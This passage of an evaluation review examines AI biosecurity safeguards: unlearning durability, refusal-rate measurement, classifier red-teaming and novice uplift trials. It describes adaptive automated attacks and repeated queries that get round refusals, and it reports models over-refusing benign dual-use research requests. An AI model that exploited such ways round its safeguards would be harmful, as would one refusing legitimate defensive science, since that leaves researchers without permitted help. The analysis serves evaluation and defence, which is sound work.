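### How quickly the knowledge returns

If a little further training restores a model's old score, unlearning probably did not remove the knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RMU reduced a model's biology score from 64.4 to 29.9 percent. A very small amount of training on text from the retain set brought it back to 62.4 percent. That text was not supposed to contain the material RMU targeted, so the model is very unlikely to have relearned the material from it.

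Most methods do badly on this check. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on a version of Llama-3-8B and found that none prevented relearning. It measured relearning on 255 biology questions held back from training. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* adds that even routine changes, such as compressing a finished model to save memory, can bring back material that seemed to be gone.

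Newer methods slow the return of unlearned knowledge. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), further training on hazardous biology raised an NPO model's accuracy from 26 to 63 percent, about the same as Zephyr-7B without unlearning. A model with the paper's added protection reached only 36 percent after the same training. Some methods fail even without a deliberate attack. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on harmless Wikipedia text. The biology scores of their filtered models did not rise after this training, and those models had also withstood training on hazardous text.

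A recovered score can also be misleading, because the model may learn something new during the test. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with questions about 200 invented authors. They used a model released before the authors were invented, so it could not have known about them. Training it on some of the questions still improved its answers to others it had never seen, presumably because it had learned patterns in how the questions were written.

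They raise the same doubt about adversarial prompts. A typical prompt is 100 tokens long and can carry about 1,500 bits of information. Answering 55 percent of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the prompt could contain the answers. In practice it may not, because the search that produces it uses only a few of the questions. The prompt may instead lead the model to use clues such as answer length. Either way, a higher score does not prove that the model had kept the knowledge.

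Feng and colleagues' second principle, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little as possible to what the model already knows. They want evaluators to state how much information their tests add and to keep it within a fixed limit. Comparing the unlearned model with one that never learned the material would also help. If the same training raises both models' scores equally, the unlearned model's recovery is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

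Rapid relearning matters less for a closed model than for an open-weight one. The Center for AI Safety points out that the developer of a closed model can always apply unlearning as the last step before offering the model to users. Unlearning may therefore still keep the knowledge from everyone who uses the model, even if further training would quickly restore it.

### The same facts supplied in the prompt

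O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous information that someone else provided. They took 1,000 abstracts of research papers from WMDP's biology text and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer without the abstract and that other people would find hard without it but trivial with it. They then tested each model on the questions twice, first without the abstract and then with it in the prompt.

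The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer, because the method disrupts the processing of any text on the subject. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protected against requests with or without the abstract. No combination worked when the researchers first trained the model on hazardous text and then supplied the abstract.

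A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject can still use facts about it that are supplied, so good performance with those facts is compatible with successful erasure. Poor performance even with those facts suggests that something is blocking the subject, which may protect better than erasure for as long as the block lasts.

Filtering would therefore offer less protection in a product that searches the web by itself. The experiment does not measure how much less, because its questions are trivial for anyone who has read the abstract. A more informative test would use questions that novices still find hard even when they have the source, such as how to adapt a method or why it failed.

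Harmless material in the prompt can also weaken unlearning. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, reduced a small model's compliance with harmful requests from 17.9 to 1.5 percent. When a legitimate scientific example came before the request, the unlearned model complied 15.8 percent of the time. That is less than half the original model's 37.4 percent under the same conditions, but about ten times the unlearned model's rate measured without the example.

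### Retained general ability

MMLU, the usual check for side effects, is too broad to detect the loss of knowledge closely related to what was unlearned. Only a few of its questions concern microbiology or computer security, so a model could lose most of its knowledge of either subject with little change in its overall score.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* adds 100 harmless expert-level questions each for biology and cybersecurity, on topics next to the hazardous ones. After biology unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell only from 58.7 to 57.6 percent, but its score on the neighbouring biology questions fell from 98 to 47 percent. An AI model wrote the questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. The questions also seem easier than those in WMDP, on which the original model scored 66 percent. Still, flawed questions are unlikely to explain a 51-point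 drop.

General ability also affects how to interpret the other checks. In the same paper, recovery attempts raised Llama-3-8B's biology score from 26.1 to 60.1 percent after unlearning with a variant of NPO, but only from 25.0 to 28.1 percent after RMU. Some of RMU's apparent robustness may come from general damage, since the RMU model's MMLU score had fallen from 60.1 to 40.2 percent, and a model that struggles with all kinds of questions will also struggle to show what it knows. The Zephyr-7B result is better evidence for RMU, because that model kept its general ability and the same recovery attempts raised its biology score only from 31.7 to 36.4 percent.

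Whether such damage counts as a failure depends on what the developer claims. It refutes the claim that unlearning removed only hazardous knowledge, but not the claim that the model has become less useful to attackers, which it may even support.

### The case for unlearning scores

WMDP is public and cheap to run, so a developer can test hundreds of versions of a model during training. A method that fails to lower the score at all is not worth an expensive trial. Two laboratories that put the same questions to the same model with the same software should also get nearly the same result, whereas trials with human participants cannot be relied on to repeat that closely.

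The Center for AI Safety makes a more ambitious argument, that a low score is stronger evidence that a model is harmless than a high score is that it is dangerous. A high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan, whereas a low-scoring one probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. This argument is weaker when the only evidence is a single score, because the model may be suppressing what it knows or may have lost only the ability to answer in that format. It is much stronger when several checks agree. A model is unlikely to help anyone with a subject if it does badly in every format, does no better on related material, regains the knowledge as slowly as a model that never had it, and can't use the facts when someone supplies them. The models that combine filtering with circuit breaking come closest to meeting these conditions, provided that users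 can't retrain them.

Barez and colleagues accept simple metrics for tracking progress but consider them unsuitable where safety depends on the result. Common practice does not yet reflect that distinction. *K-Bench* reports that the main benchmarks test only one kind of model output and count unlearning as successful if nothing leaks there. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) still uses WMDP accuracy as its main measure of forgetting.

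That paper also uses 80 percent of the WMDP questions to develop its method and keeps 20 percent for the final test. RMU's developers trained without any of the questions, so that a lower score would have to reflect lost knowledge of the wider subject. Holding questions back is a reasonable precaution, but the held-back questions share the style and sources of the others. In chemistry, there are only about 82 of them. A score of 25 percent on 82 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points, compared with about 4 for the full set of 408.

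## Checking what refusal rates measure

A refusal rate depends on the tester's choice of harmful requests, the judge that reads the model's responses, and the rule for which responses count as refusals. Changing any of these can shift the rate by tens of percentage points, even when the model stays the same.

### Requests, judges and scoring rules

The 88.9 percent that Reflection AI published for Beam comes from the company's own test, which has 100 conversations for each of 15 kinds of harm. The kinds range from biological weapons to copyright and adult sexual content, and in about half of the conversations the user tries to get round the model's limits. Human annotators labelled each request as clearly harmless, ambiguous but harmless, ambiguous but harmful, or clearly harmful. The headline figure averages over both harmful labels and all 15 kinds of harm, so biological weapons make up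 only a small part of it. Other sets of harmful requests give other figures:

| Harmful requests | Share that Beam refused or redirected |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmful, all 15 kinds | 94.7% |
| All harmful, all 15 kinds | 88.9% |
| Ambiguous but harmful, all 15 kinds | 83.4% |
| Biological weapons only | 83.3% |
| BioTIER, all high-risk requests | 64.6% |
| BioTIER, catastrophic risks only | 62.9% |

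The scoring rules also differ, but in a way that favours Beam on BioTIER. If a model gives only general background instead of what the user asked for, BioTIER counts the response as a refusal, while Reflection's own test counts it as a failure. Beam still did much worse on BioTIER, so the requests themselves probably explain most of the gap. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists write BioTIER's requests in varied tones and framings, so that a model could not simply react to alarming words.

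The choice of requests can even reverse which of two models looks safer. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests in matched sets of three. The requests in each set have nearly the same wording but different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or other protein from the most tightly regulated organisms. They call the last group dual-use, meaning that the work could serve good or harmful ends. Another 15 requests are for help with something harmful and give no legitimate purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 percent of those 15 but only 17 percent of the dual-use requests. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 11 percent of the 15 and 42 percent of the dual-use requests.

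Kimi K2.6 is a more extreme case. It refused 94.6 percent of the matched requests, the highest rate among the models Weidener and colleagues tested, but under 30 percent of BioTIER's high-risk requests. Part of this difference may come from the hosting services the testers used, since some add their own filters.

Most testers now use AI models to judge responses. Reflection AI checked its judge against three people on 600 responses, and the judge agreed with the majority 91.5 percent of the time. That is good agreement, but the remaining 8.5 percent is not much smaller than the 11.1 percent of harmful requests that Beam failed to refuse. If most of the judge's errors were in the same direction, they could change the 11.1 percent figure considerably.

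The same open-weight model can also get different scores from different testers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1 percent of BioTIER's high-risk requests when Marshall and colleagues ran the test, and 61.3 percent when Reflection AI ran it. Both used the March 2026 version but different juries of three AI models, and Reflection's jury included gpt-oss-120b itself. They may also have run the model with different settings, so the juries may not explain the difference.

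Scorers can disagree about whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. Across the models in RefusalBench, outright refusals and deflections made up 30.2 percent of responses. Including partial answers and empty or irrelevant ones raises the figure to 47.3 percent. The ranking of the models hardly changes, so the scoring rule affects comparisons between models less than it affects estimates of how often each one refuses.

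A refusal rate can also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on July 2, with the same requests and the same grading:

| Model | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

A filter around the model produced nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July but none in May. The safeguard being tested would therefore have changed during a trial with human participants that ran from May to July.

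### Refusing a request and removing useful content

A yes-or-no refusal score does not show how useful an answer is. A safeguard can make an answer less useful without refusing the request, or add a warning that leaves the answer just as useful. BioTIER counts any substantive response as a failure to refuse, even if it is incomplete, wrong or full of warnings. Marshall and colleagues state that their score is therefore an upper limit on how much information a model may give away, not a measure of how much that information would help anyone. In RefusalBench, half of the 18 leading models tended to give hedged, partial help with dual-use requests.

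One remedy is to compare each answer with what the model would have written without safeguards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, when they paid people to attack Anthropic's classifiers. For each of eight target questions, an AI model listed the points a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as an unsafeguarded model's answer. This comes much closer to measuring removal than a refusal count does, although an answer just below the halfway mark counts as safe. It also depends on AI models correctly recognising which points an answer contains.

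Mahato tested whether AI models can do a related job, which is to tell which of two answers contains more practical detail. The pairs were identical except for one harmless placeholder sentence, such as an instruction to set an unnamed setting to an unnamed value. Three models scored both answers on several criteria at once, and the study made 7,200 judgments in all. To qualify as an answer-checker, a model had to meet several requirements that Mahato had fixed in advance:

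| Checker | Right direction (at least 90%) | Worst criterion (at least 80%) | Changed its verdict when the answers swapped places (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.4% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 14.2% |
| o4-mini | 40.6% | 10.3% | 13.4% |

None of the three qualified, partly because of how Mahato posed the question. When the models only had to decide whether one answer had more, less or the same amount of a single named property as another, they were right 79 to 93 percent of the time. This result is encouraging for future checkers, but spotting an inserted placeholder is easier than judging whether a paragraph of real biology would help someone.

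### Which safeguard did the refusing

In the rest of the study, Mahato examines which part of a system is responsible for a refusal. Many products add their own filter to another company's model. If the provider refuses a request outright, the filter has nothing to act on. Otherwise the model drafts an answer, and the filter can allow it, add a warning, remove parts of it or refuse. Mahato calls the last three "interventions". The "uplift" in the study's title means a change in benchmark results, and the study did not measure what people could do.

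A good safeguard intervenes on harmful requests and leaves similar benign ones alone. Mahato therefore defines

selectivity = share of dual-use requests with an intervention − share of matched benign requests with an intervention,

and splits it into two parts:

selectivity of the whole system = selectivity of the provider alone + change made by the filter.

The main experiment combined two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three filters. Two of the filters were AI models, and the third applied fixed rules about wording and layout. To pass, a combination had to be selective on the 47 matched sets from RefusalBench. It also had to intervene on no more than 20 percent of routine biology questions, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Two of the six combinations passed, both with Opus:

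| Claude Opus 4.5 with | Dual-use interventions | Benign interventions | Selectivity | Filter's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | +55.3 points | |
| Rule-based filter | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | +55.3 points | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as filter | 47 of 47 | 23 of 47 | +51.1 points | −4.3 |

The provider had already refused every dual-use request, so neither filter had a harmful draft to stop, yet the final results alone would have made both look strongly selective. The Gemini filter slightly worsened the results because two of its replies were malformed, and the study's rules counted those as interventions. With no harmful drafts to stop, the experiment could not show whether the filters help. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the provider refused nothing, the two filters that met the limit on routine questions added 6.4 and 2.1 points, and neither gain was clearly different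 from zero.

Mahato then tried the two passing combinations on 104 new pairs of requests, each with one benign and one hostile version. Both remained selective, but the system with the Gemini filter intervened on 40.4 percent of the benign requests and the one with the rule-based filter on 29.8 percent. Both combinations failed because the upper bounds on these rates, the highest values that the data could plausibly support, were 51.8 and 40.9 percent, above the limit of 20 percent. The provider alone had refused 31 of the 104 benign requests, and an added filter cannot undo those refusals. The benign and hostile labels came with a public dataset that AI models had largely generated, so an expert might disagree with some of them.

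An unusual feature of the study is a table that gives the strongest claim each result allows. In simplified form:

| What the study examined | Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whole systems on the main test | Two of six passed | Workable settings exist among the six |
| Source of the selectivity | Provider +55.3; filters −4.3 and 0.0 | One effect, which belongs to the provider |
| New pairs of requests | Still selective | The effect persists on this benchmark |
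| Benign requests | Upper bounds of 51.8% and 40.9% | No confirmation that the system spares legitimate users |
| Answer-checkers | None qualified | No claim about content removed from answers |
| Real-world outcomes | Not measured | No claim that biological risk fell |

An ordinary refusal rate supports a weaker claim than the first row does, because it is measured without benign requests. Developers who go straight from such a rate to a claim about misuse skip every row in between. The second row is the easiest to add, because the developer only has to run the same requests with the new safeguard switched off.

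### Beam's refusal rate and its uplift trial

Reflection AI published Beam's refusal rate alongside its trial of 20 novices, and the two results seem to agree. Beam refused more harmful requests than Kimi K3. On biological weapons, Beam refused or redirected 83.3 percent of requests and Kimi 63.0 percent. The novices who used Beam also wrote worse plans for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus.

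The novices worked with only their assigned model, which they knew by an alias. An expert then graded each plan on 14 weighted pass-or-fail criteria, which made up 80 percent of the score. The other 20 percent depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages in order.

Only three of the 20 people scored above zero, one with Beam and two with Kimi, which is as even a split as three people allow. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but most of that gap comes from a single Kimi user. The trial therefore gives almost no evidence that the model that refused more often was also less helpful.

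A larger trial of the same design would still not validate the refusal rate, because Kimi K3 differs from Beam in more than its safeguards. Kimi refuses less, but it also performs better on advanced biology, scoring 47.9 percent on a test of difficult research questions where Beam scored 37.9. Either difference could help its users write better plans. To measure the effect of Beam's refusals, researchers would need a group using a version of Beam without refusal training. To calculate the proportion of uplift those refusals remove, they would also need a group with no model.

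The refusal rate does not explain the trial's result either. Most Kimi users also scored zero, even though Kimi answered far more of the test requests, so refusals cannot be the only reason novices fail at this task. If Beam had refused half as often, nine of its ten users might still have scored zero. The participants also used a pre-release version of Beam, while the 88.9 percent figure is for the released model.

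### What happens when people keep asking

A refusal rate describes a single request, but someone with a project can make many. If a model refuses each request with probability r, and the requests are independent, then

chance of at least one answer in n requests = 1 − rⁿ.

With r = 0.889 and n = 10, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.31, or about 69 percent. With Beam's refusal rate for biological weapons, 83.3 percent, the chance is 84 percent. A refusal rate that sounds high therefore offers little protection against someone who asks ten unrelated questions and needs an answer to only one.

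Real requests are not independent, and the dependence can work in either direction. The table shows invented cases that all start from a refusal rate of 88.9 percent:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one answer in ten requests |
|---|---|
| Every request is independent | 69% |
| The model always refuses some topics and always answers others, and all ten requests concern one topic | 11% |
| The chance of an answer rises by 5 points after each refusal, as the person learns | 99% |
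| Requests are independent, but each refusal carries a 20% chance that the developer closes the account | 37% |

Some evidence supports the second row. When Mahato sent the same requests to Claude Opus 4.5 three times, the provider made the same decision every time. Failures also cluster by subject. Among the four models that refused most on BioTIER, one theme accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the requests that the models wrongly answered. Marshall and colleagues don't name the theme, for safety reasons. Someone whose project falls under it gets help most of the time, while others may get almost none.

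The third row is more realistic for a determined attacker. The security company Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each harmful goal and adapt as it went. Reflection AI reports that few individual attempts worked, but the attacker still reached most of its goals in cyber misuse, influence operations and general harmful content. In biology and chemistry, it reached fewer than half. Even a 1 percent chance per attempt would give an 87 percent chance of success over 200 independent attempts. People may not need so many attempts. In the trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks, most participants reported little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards.

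Monitoring can lower a user's chance of getting an answer, because each refused request can also alert the developer to the user, who may then be banned. In the last row of the table, the threat of a ban nearly halves that chance, although the model refuses just as often. The benefit shrinks if banned users return under new accounts. It disappears for anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Beam privately, since the developer never sees the requests.

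The calculation can also overstate the danger, because one answer is rarely enough. If a project needs five separate answers and the person makes ten independent requests for each, the chance of getting all five is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16 percent. To predict misuse from a refusal rate, researchers would have to know how many answers a project needs, which of them are available elsewhere, and how strongly refusals of related requests are correlated.

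### Block rates and false alarms

Developers usually publish how much ordinary traffic their classifiers block and how well the classifiers resist attack. An earlier Anthropic system blocked 0.38 percent of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a newer version flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges when they ran it on live traffic without acting on its decisions.

Even with such a low figure, the classifier could block a small group of users often. If one exchange in 1,000 concerned advanced biology or chemistry, and all the blocked exchanges were in that group, the classifier would block half of the group. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system raised false alarms on 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from a general-knowledge test, but on 26 percent of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such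 errors at the same level of protection.

Most blocks may also affect innocent people, even with an excellent classifier. If one request in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon and the classifier catches every such request, a block rate of 0.05 percent means 50 blocks for each real attempt. A developer that banned every user after one block would be wrong 49 times out of 50, so bans need further evidence.

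Cunningham and colleagues measure resistance to attack by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which are ways to get harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to a version of the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 queries to one that reads each answer together with the request. The second system's rate per query is about half the first's, but with only two vulnerabilities found in it, chance could easily explain the difference. The final system did best of those they tested. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model does.

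This is better evidence than a refusal rate on a fixed list, because the testers could adapt. The rate per thousand queries still depends on their skill and effort. Experts outside the paid programme broke an intermediate version that the programme's participants had failed to break, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Without such tests, a low false-alarm rate is weak evidence of safety. Mahato applied a small, established classifier for toxic language to answers from two models. At the chosen settings, it blocked 4.4 and 7.7 percent of legitimate biology questions, well within the 20 percent limit, but its selectivity was zero. This may be partly because many of the answers were too long for the classifier to process in full.

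### What over-refusal costs defenders

A model can achieve a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtract the share of benign requests refused from the share of dual-use requests refused, a difference that statisticians call Youden's J and that matches Mahato's selectivity. The models below are in order of their overall refusal rate:

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Difference |
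|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 67 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 79 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | Under 1 point |

Grok 4.20 best separated benign requests from dual-use ones but ranked only seventh of 19 in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Opus 4.6, with no gain on dual-use requests because Opus 4.6 already refused them all.

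But the difference is only as reliable as the labels. One of the dual-use requests is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and a scientist might start work on an antidote with the same request. A model that refuses it scores well on this measure but may be obstructing defensive research.

Estimates of over-refusal, like refusal rates, depend on which requests are tested. Beam answered 97.2 percent of BioTIER's benign requests. On Reflection AI's own test, it answered 87.7 percent of the clearly harmless requests but 70.8 percent of the ambiguous ones that annotators judged harmless. It refused or redirected 3.4 percent of a sample of ordinary chat requests. People who work on vaccines, diagnostics or outbreak response are likely to ask the ambiguous kind, so an average over ordinary users is a poor guide to how often a model refuses them.

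How much a refusal hinders a scientist also depends on how they use the model. A person can reword a question or ask a colleague. Weidener and colleagues point out that an automated research program that relies on a model for a series of steps may stop at the first refusal. If the model has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing each of ten steps, about 40 percent of runs will fail.

The number of benign requests a model refuses is itself a surrogate for harm to defenders. A refusal may delay a scientist by the minute it takes to ask another model, or it may delay a vaccine by weeks. Measuring that harm would require a trial in which defenders, as well as people standing in for attackers, do the same work with and without the safeguard.

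## Comparing benchmark scores with what people can do

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). At the time, nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do anything in a laboratory that a beginner with a search engine could not.

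In two studies published in 2026, researchers gave novices models of that generation and compared them with novices who had only the internet:

| | Computer study | Laboratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Scale AI and SecureBio | Active Site |
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Safeguards on the models | On | Safety classifiers off |
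| Main measure | Accuracy across eight sets of biology tasks | Completing three core laboratory tasks |
| Result with internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Result with models as well | Over 17% | 5.2% |

Both groups of model users had o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences between models probably explain little of the contrast. Refusals can't explain it either, because the laboratory participants faced fewer safeguards. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the tasks, the participants and the definition of success.

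### Novices on computer tasks

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran the computer study with SecureBio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes two sets of participants. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between having models and having only the internet, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each worked in only one condition, typically on a single long coding task.

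Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without, which is a large gain. The study's headline says 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18 percent.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with models, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. On a test about human pathogens, the same groups scored 10.4, 41.3 and 31.0 percent. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5 percent, higher than the 25.3 percent for novices with models. These comparisons favour the novices somewhat, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had up to 90.

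The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2 percent, almost twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the models alone scored 60.5 percent and novices using them scored 42.2 percent. The novices did not simply copy the models' answers. The study found that 83 percent tried to verify what a model told them and that about half were unsure which model to believe. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, people using models scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent, so a model's own score can be higher or lower than its users' scores.

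Models did not improve novices' scores on a long virology exercise, where novices averaged 58.2 percent without models and 53.4 percent with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this left participants with only the work of reading it, not finding it. If so, much of what the models contributed on other tasks was finding the right source. Refusals may also have contributed, since two of four models refused most or all of the exercise when the researchers gave it to them directly. About 15 participants did this task, so neither explanation is certain.

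The written results depend heavily on the ten people who produced them. Participants also knew whether they had access to models, and a few found some of the public questions posted online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data early for one test. None of these problems seems large enough to create a threefold difference across so many tests, although they make the exact size of the difference uncertain.

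The study's second headline result is its report that 89.6 percent of participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This figure comes from free-form notes that participants wrote after each task, not from answers to a question. An AI model checked the notes for complaints about refusals or filters. The suggested topics for the notes did not include safeguards, so someone who met a refusal and never mentioned it counted as having had no difficulty. The labels also look noisy. Another label, for refusals by a model, was applied to 24.7 percent of participants with models and 22.1 percent of those without, even though the second group had no model that could refuse them.

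The notes suggest that safeguards rarely frustrated people enough to make them complain. The notes cannot show how much the safeguards reduced accuracy, because no group used the same models without safeguards.

### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with access to language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with access to the internet but with AI tools blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in.

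Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, a sequence that stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants also had to measure liquids accurately before these tasks and measure RNA after them. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

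Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The rates for individual tasks below follow from the differences and ratios that the trial published:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
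| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value that indicates no difference. Since so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also pooled the results. Their analysis accounted for differences in skill between participants and used the results from each task to help estimate the models' effects on the others, assuming those effects were related. They estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the true effect is above 1.

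The researchers added this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it does make very large effects unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* draws the same conclusion from the main result, which gave the organisation "some confidence there was not a large effect". But the pooled interval is also consistent with models more than doubling the success rate. If that increase carried over to real attacks, expected harm would more than double, other things being equal.

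Some secondary results also favour the models. People with models finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of the model group grew the cells successfully, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers made several comparisons and did not adjust for this.

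The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps. More of the model group than of the comparison group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. With more than eight weeks, participants might have turned some of this progress into completed tasks, and an attacker would not have that time limit.

People who exchanged more text with models were not significantly more likely to grow the cells. In the model group, 40 percent never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

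Experts had expected a much bigger difference. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to the trial report, they forecast that models would more than double the share of novices completing the core sequence, from 12 percent with the internet to 27 percent. Both forecasts were too high. Active Site's own planning figures were further off, at 18.8 and 40.4 percent. Because so few novices completed the sequence, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

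The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. Other conditions made the trial harder, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

The trial ran with the safety classifiers off, so it measured the uplift that a safeguard would have to remove. The main measure showed no uplift, since the model group did 1.4 percentage points worse than the control group.

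An earlier and much smaller pilot suggests some uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory three days to do the insulin task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. The paper reports four successes with o1 and three without after a second attempt, but the attempts it describes add up to only two successes without o1.

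The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. Volunteers using an early version of the set-up with voice and video repeatedly got instructions from the model to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. A text benchmark would not have detected either problem.

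### Wrong plans and failed experiments

The most obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies is that a model can give novices knowledge but not manual skill. The DNA task seemed to confirm this. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with access to models requested the right materials, but only 12 produced the right DNA, so most of the failures appeared to happen during the lab work.

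In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that changes this picture. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a way to join them. This is a problem that a person can solve entirely on a computer. The trial had counted people as right if the correct pieces were among those they requested, but many had requested several others too. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to find out which pieces each person actually used in their last attempt:

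| People in the model group | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that could work | Not checked | 29 |
| Produced the right DNA | 12 | 12 |

Forty-eight people requested materials and failed. By the original count, 4 of them failed at the planning stage. By the new count, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, and the other 17 failed despite a workable plan. The success rate among people with a workable plan therefore rises from 21 percent (12 of 56) to 41 percent (12 of 29).

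Records of the conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice. The original trial report also describes models recommending incorrect sequences and materials. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written requests much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

The reanalysis is convincing about where many attempts went wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how many would have succeeded with better advice. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful or more able, and so more likely to succeed in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether those with bad plans would have failed later anyway, so they say that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41 percent.

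The task was hard for novices whatever help they had. Only 14 of the 76 people in the internet group, who had no model, produced the right DNA, so bad advice from models can't explain why the rest failed. The reanalysis helps explain why having a model did not make the task easier.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

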